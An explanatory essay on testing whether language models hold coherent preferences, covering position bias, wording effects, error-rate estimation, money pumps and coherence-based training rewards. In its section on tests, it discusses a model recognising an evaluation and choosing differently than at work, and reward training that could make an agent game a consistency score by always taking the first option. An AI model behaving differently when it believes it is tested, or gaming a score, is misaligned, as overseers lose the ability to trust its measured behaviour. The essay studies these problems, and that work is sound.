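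Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had a strong position bias, meaning those that would choose the task in one position at least 76% of the time when both tasks were equally attractive. For the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 with 14 models left. It was still statistically significant, but the rank correlation was not (−0.43, p = 0.13). For the work assignments, the correlation weakened to −0.25 with 13 models, which could easily be chance.

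They nevertheless prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whether the cause is position bias or inconsistent values. That is reasonable for judging how predictably a model will act, but always taking the first option tells us very little about whether a model has coherent values. The same habit counts against a model in this study, though it can help the model pass the ladder test. The evidence that capable models have more coherent preferences is therefore fairly good for the Quora questions and weak for the work assignments.

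This doesn't contradict the ladder results, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for cycles among fixed sets of tasks, while Ajayi and colleagues improved one option and checked whether its curve ever fell. Two of the three models that appear in both studies are at opposite ends of the capability index, with Llama 3.1 8B at 12 and GPT-5.4 at 57. On the ladders, 60.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's curves never fell, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Their ladder scores are almost the same despite the gap in capability, but we can't conclude that their values are equally coherent, because a model can score well by ignoring improvements.

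## How to tell a principled exception from an error

A model that refuses the improved option can lose marks on the ladder test whatever its reason. The refusal is a principled exception if it rests on a stable reason that also predicts when the refusal will stop. It is a systematic error if it has a repeatable cause that the chooser would not accept as a reason, such as the order of the options. It is noise if no stable feature of the options or the situation predicts it.

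### What each refusal denies

Taking B over A++ contradicts someone's other choices only if several premises hold. Each refusal below denies one of them.

| What she refuses | Premise the refusal denies | Change that should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot soup in a heatwave | The options have stayed the same | A cold day |
| The largest slice of cake | She cares only about what she ends up with | The host serves it to her |
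| A free course, in front of classmates | She cares only about what she ends up with | Classmates will not find out |
| A typing contract with no penalty | She cares only about what she ends up with, not which choices stay open | Immediate pay for each field |
| A cookie with $2 | She ranks A++ above A overall | A believable reason for the money |
| A superb wine | She ranks A++ above A overall | No ordinary wine to follow |
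| Eight pancakes | She ranks A++ above A overall | Permission to leave some |
| A free chocolate bar | She ranks A++ above A overall | A missed lunch |
| A career with a small raise | She prefers A to B | A much larger raise |
| The larger dinner set, seen alone | Her choice shows her preference | Seeing both sets |
| The cheaper of two health plans | Her choice shows her preference | A table of total costs |
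| Anything, by a slip | Her choice shows her preference | Asking again |

The last column lets an observer test each explanation. If the guest also refuses the large slice when the host serves it to her, politeness wasn't her reason.

It also suggests that a refusal was probably a mistake if rearranging facts the person already knew is enough to end it. An employee who switches health plans after seeing a table of total costs has learned nothing that her brochure didn't already imply. By contrast, the guest changes her mind when something she cares about changes, and the student offered $2 changes hers when she learns something new about the offer.

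### Confirm the premises

Suppose an AI agent buys paper for a company. It chooses a new supplier's paper at $40 a box (A) over the usual supplier's at $45 (B). But when the new supplier offers the same paper at $10 (A++), the agent chooses B.

An evaluator should first offer the agent the $10 and $40 boxes together. If it takes the $40 box, it ranks A above B and B above A++, and the evaluator was wrong to assume that it would rank a cheaper box higher. There is a cycle to explain only if it takes the $10 box.

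She should also let the agent answer "no preference", because a forced choice between boxes it can't rank could look like part of a cycle.

However, allowing a third answer, such as "no preference", brings its own instability. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for advice on 240 serious decisions, such as whether to have a treatment, and let them answer yes, no or uncertain. Each question came in two versions that described the same odds differently, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The answer changed between versions in 32.4% of cases, but it went from yes to no or the reverse in only 0.6%. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The evaluator therefore can't rely on a single "no preference" answer and has to repeat that question like any other.

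### Estimate the error rate

*Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) explains how the true-and-error model separates slips from stable choices. The model assumes that a chooser has one stable answer to each question during a session and sometimes gives the other answer by accident.

Suppose the evaluator tests the agent on many products and asks each question twice. The agent takes B over A++ for 20% of the products on each occasion, and for 15% on both. Let p be the share of products for which B is its stable choice, and e the chance of an accidental answer. Then

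p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.20

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e² = 0.15

The agent took B only the first time for 5% of products and only the second time for another 5%, so its answer changed for 10%. An answer changes when exactly one of the two is an accident, which gives

2e(1 − e) = 0.10, so e ≈ 0.053.

Putting this into the first equation gives

p = (0.2000 − 0.0528) / (1 − 0.1056) ≈ 0.165.

The error rate is about 5%, and stable reversals occur for about 16% of products. If all the reversals had been errors, the agent would have chosen B both times for only 4% of products (0.20 × 0.20).

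This version of the model assumes that the agent is equally likely to slip whether its stable choice is B or A++. Without that assumption, the same figures would fit any share of stable reversals from about 15% to 27%, though more repeats would narrow the range.

Birnbaum used the method on 220 students choosing between gambles on the colour of a marble. In one question, the first gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 depending on the colour, and the second paid $8 for every colour. A quarter of the answers favoured the second gamble, although it was never better. After allowing for error, he estimated that 18% of the students stably preferred it.

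Most of these students liked a sure thing. Among the 89 who usually chose certain payments in other questions, the estimated share was 45%, compared with 3% among the rest. Birnbaum suggests that some of them looked for the safe gamble without comparing the prizes. He warns that a "true" preference in his model need not be correct, and he wouldn't expect people to keep making this choice if someone pointed out the mistake. Repeating a question can show that a choice is stable, but people can also make the same choice each time because they rely on a mistaken shortcut.

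### Vary the order and the wording

The calculation also assumes that the accidents on the two occasions are independent, but a model that receives the same text twice may repeat its mistake. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, a model picked the same winner in 98.6% of identical repeats, but swapping the order of the two statements changed its answer for almost 9% of pairs. An evaluator who only repeated identical questions would estimate an error rate of about 0.7%. If she swapped the order and counted every change as an accident, the estimate would be about 4.6%.

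Order effects are hard to subtract because they can vary from question to question. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* leaned towards the second statement in one study but showed almost no order bias in another. Wang and colleagues estimated each model's position bias and removed it from the preference scores. For a model like the one in *JEV versus LLMs*, a single correction for all questions would be wrong, so asking every question in both orders is safer.

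Position bias has become small for strong models answering factual questions in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer among four positions in the MMLU test. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 percentage points when it reasoned step by step in English, but by 20.8 points in Chinese. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length showed almost no bias.

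The order of the options can affect a model's answer to a preference question, especially when the options are close, because there may be no correct answer to outweigh it. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model, compared the work of other models. Averaging its judgements over both orders still left cycles for 4.0% of instructions when the three models it judged differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were similar. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing among as many as 160 candidates tended to pick ones near the start of the list, even when the numbering was reversed, so tests of contraction consistency should use short menus.

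Wording can matter much more than random variation. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the same wording for three of their models, the answers disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% between the success wording and the failure wording.

Rewording a question tests for error only if the meaning stays the same. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers are not evidence of failure if two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people who rate prompts for harm. When two prompts make the same request in different words, a difference in ratings must come from the wording, but raters may have a good reason to rate different requests differently.

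Choices that change with the surrounding task are harder to judge. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five models choose between countries and between outcomes, either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices between countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. Across all five models, the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts.

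These shifts may not be errors. A writer may pick different examples for Reddit and for a teacher, and Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. The evaluator should keep the task fixed while measuring the error rate, then repeat the test for each kind of work the model will do.

### Remove the supposed reason

Once the evaluator knows that a refusal is stable, she can remove the reason that might justify it. If she thinks the paper-buying agent distrusts the $10 offer, she can add that the supplier is clearing a warehouse and that the company has inspected the boxes. If she thinks it is refusing a large delivery for lack of storage, she can let it return what it doesn't need. If she thinks it cares how a purchase will look to other suppliers, she can keep the purchase confidential. Each change should end the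 refusals that depend on that reason and leave the others unchanged.

Any extra sentence might change a model's answer, so she also needs a control. In some versions of the $10 offer, she could replace the sentence about the inspection with an equally long one that gives no reason to trust the offer, such as a description of the supplier's office. If this restores the agent's interest as often as the inspection does, suspicion is a poor explanation for the agent's refusal.

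The same method can identify a systematic error. Zhang and colleagues rewrote their questions to give both the chance of success and the chance of failure. The models could already have worked out one from the other, but the share of answers that changed between the two wordings fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as between identical repeats. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves reduced it only to 22.8%. The original differences therefore came from how the questions presented the odds, which few people would accept as a reason for different advice.

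Birnbaum's explanation also passed a test of this kind, though not perfectly. If some students just looked for the sure thing, they should do well when the sure thing is the better option. When he offered a choice between a certain $8 and gambles that never paid more than $5, stable mistakes among the 89 cautious students fell to between 6% and 12%. But looking for the sure thing should have prevented these mistakes altogether, so it can't be the whole explanation.

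### Get the reason in advance

An evaluator who looks for a reason after seeing the refusals will usually find one. If she tries 20 irrelevant explanations, each with a 5% chance of appearing to fit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. She should therefore ask the agent for its rule first, then test that rule on new offers.

Suppose the agent says that it refuses prices more than 60% below the market rate unless something explains them. On 100 new offers, this rule predicts 18 refusals. The agent refuses 16, including 14 of the 18. The rule is right about 94 offers, but a rule that predicted no refusals would be right about 84, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. The rule also correctly predicted 14 of the 16 refusals and wrongly predicted only four, which is more informative. Even then, the result covers a limited range of cases. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*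 (2026) notes that passing a consistency test doesn't establish consistency for new items or new prompts.

The new offers matter because a model's account of itself may be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. They also cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, in which different models reported nearly identical values but often behaved quite differently from those reports.

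Those studies concern general values, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues raises the same doubt about particular choices. It required a short explanation with every answer. When a model answers yes to a treatment with a 60% chance of success but gives an uncertain answer about one with a 40% chance of not succeeding, its explanations may mention the odds, benefits and risks. These are the same in both versions, so they can't explain why the answer changed.

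The models' reports of their own confidence were also hard to interpret. They rated their confidence 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale under the failure wording, but people who read a sample of responses found no clear difference in how certain these sounded.

A model may have a reason it can't state. If it stops refusing only when the evaluator explains why the price is low, that is better evidence that it suspected the offer than any reason it gives. But a rule that predicts choices well can also describe a mistake. For example, "take the sure thing" would have predicted many of the bad choices in Birnbaum's experiment.

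### Offer a revision

The evaluator can show the agent its three choices, explain the cycle, and let it change any of them or none. If it now prefers the $40 box to the $10 box, it is standing by its suspicion of the cheap offer. If it now takes the $10 box over the usual supplier's, it is treating the refusal as a mistake.

People sometimes change their choices to fit even an absurd rule, and a model may also go along with whatever the evaluator suggests. To check for this, the evaluator should sometimes present three consistent choices and describe them as a cycle. An agent that revises these as readily as it revises real cycles is responding to the accusation. The evaluator should also repeat the exercise in separate conversations, since a change that appears in only one of them may be another accident.

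### Look for a way to exploit it

The evaluator can then test the agent with a money pump. She gives it a contract for the $10 paper and offers to swap it for one for the usual supplier's paper. Next she offers the new supplier's $40 paper for a $1 fee, and then the $10 paper again for another $1. If the agent distrusts the $10 paper, it should refuse the last trade, which would suggest that its earlier choice of the $10 box over the $40 one was the mistake. If it keeps accepting all three trades, it pays fees and gains nothing.

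Escaping a money pump doesn't prove that a refusal was reasonable. An employee with no cycle in her preferences can still lose hundreds of dollars a year by buying a dominated health plan. A good reason for refusing can also be exploited. A competitor that knew the agent avoids suspicious bargains could post an absurdly low price in the new supplier's name and drive the agent back to its usual supplier. That risk affects how much the policy might cost, but not whether the agent is consistent.

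### Choices that the model knows are tests

All these steps assume that the model chooses during the test as it would at work. A model that recognises a consistency test could answer carefully and consistently but choose differently when spending a company's money, so the test would overstate its coherence. The model might also turn down a suspicious offer because it thinks the evaluator wants to see caution.

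A model can easily recognise a bare question about a strange pair of outcomes as a test, and such questions can give unusual results even when it doesn't. Trhlik and colleagues found that asking about outcomes with no surrounding task produced the second most distinctive ranking of their five contexts, after the Reddit post. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, in two when it was writing a video script, and in none when it had no task. An evaluator who used only the bare question would have missed this. The experiment doesn't show that the model thought it was being tested, because the news article and the Reddit post gave the same result as the bare question. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that the model's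 preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

The best protection is to put the choice inside ordinary work. The evaluator could add a $10 offer to a real list of suppliers and compare the agent's purchase with its answer to a direct question. Wang and colleagues did part of this by making models start the tasks they chose. If the two results differ, she should rely on the purchase when predicting what the agent will buy.

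### Excusing too much or too little

An evaluator who accepts any explanation that removes the cycle will never find an incoherent model, because some such explanation always exists, as with Herb and his car shares. She can prevent this by requiring that the reason be given in advance and that it predict when the refusal will stop. If a stable refusal survives every change she tries, she should record it as unexplained. She has no evidence for a hidden reason, but there may be one she didn't think to remove.

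The opposite mistake is to decide beforehand what every coherent chooser must want. When Ajayi and colleagues asked Claude to write their ladders, they told it that a rational agent should prefer each step to the one below. That instruction is sensible for ten minutes of happiness, but a similar one would be wrong for paper that gets cheaper and cheaper. Their test partly avoids this problem because it measures the model's preferences between states of the world. Manners and signalling are reasons not to take something, so they give a model little reason to prefer a world with less happiness.

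Which mistake is worse depends on what the model does. If it only recommends paper to a human buyer, the company may miss a bargain because someone excused a strange refusal. Training the model out of a justified suspicion could lose the company far more money if the model can pay suppliers itself.

### Coherence as a training reward

Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their framework as a reward signal for training more coherent agents, and they cite earlier work that trained models for consistency to make them less sycophantic and harder to manipulate. In *Aligning with Logic* (2024), Liu, Guo and colleagues estimated a single ranking from contradictory human comparisons, then trained models on comparisons that fitted it. The models became more consistent without agreeing any less with people's preferences. But a single ranking removes every cycle from the data, whether the rater was careless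 or had a good reason for it.

Rewarding strict monotonicity could do more damage. Suppose the paper-buying agent chooses between the usual supplier's $45 box and seven offers from the new supplier.

| New supplier's price | $40 | $35 | $30 | $25 | $20 | $10 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent accepts | 60% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 5% |

If very low prices often mean fraud, it is sensible for an agent to accept a $5 offer less often than a $25 one. But the agent then fails a test that requires its acceptance rate never to fall as the price drops. Training could fix the score by making the agent accept the $5 offer at least as often as the $25 one. It could also make the agent ignore the price or always pick whichever offer comes first, because a constant acceptance rate also passes. Each change would leave the company worse off.

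The same reward could also work against agents built to stop at a target or, like Thornley's, to have no preference about how long they run.

A safer reward would require consistency only across changes that nobody would defend as reasons, such as swapping two options or describing the same odds in equivalent words. Even this needs a second check, because an agent could be consistent by always giving the same answer. For changes that improve an option, a developer could reward the agent only if it both refused the unexplained $5 offer and accepted the same offer after a trustworthy inspection. An agent that always accepted or always refused would fail one of the two cases.
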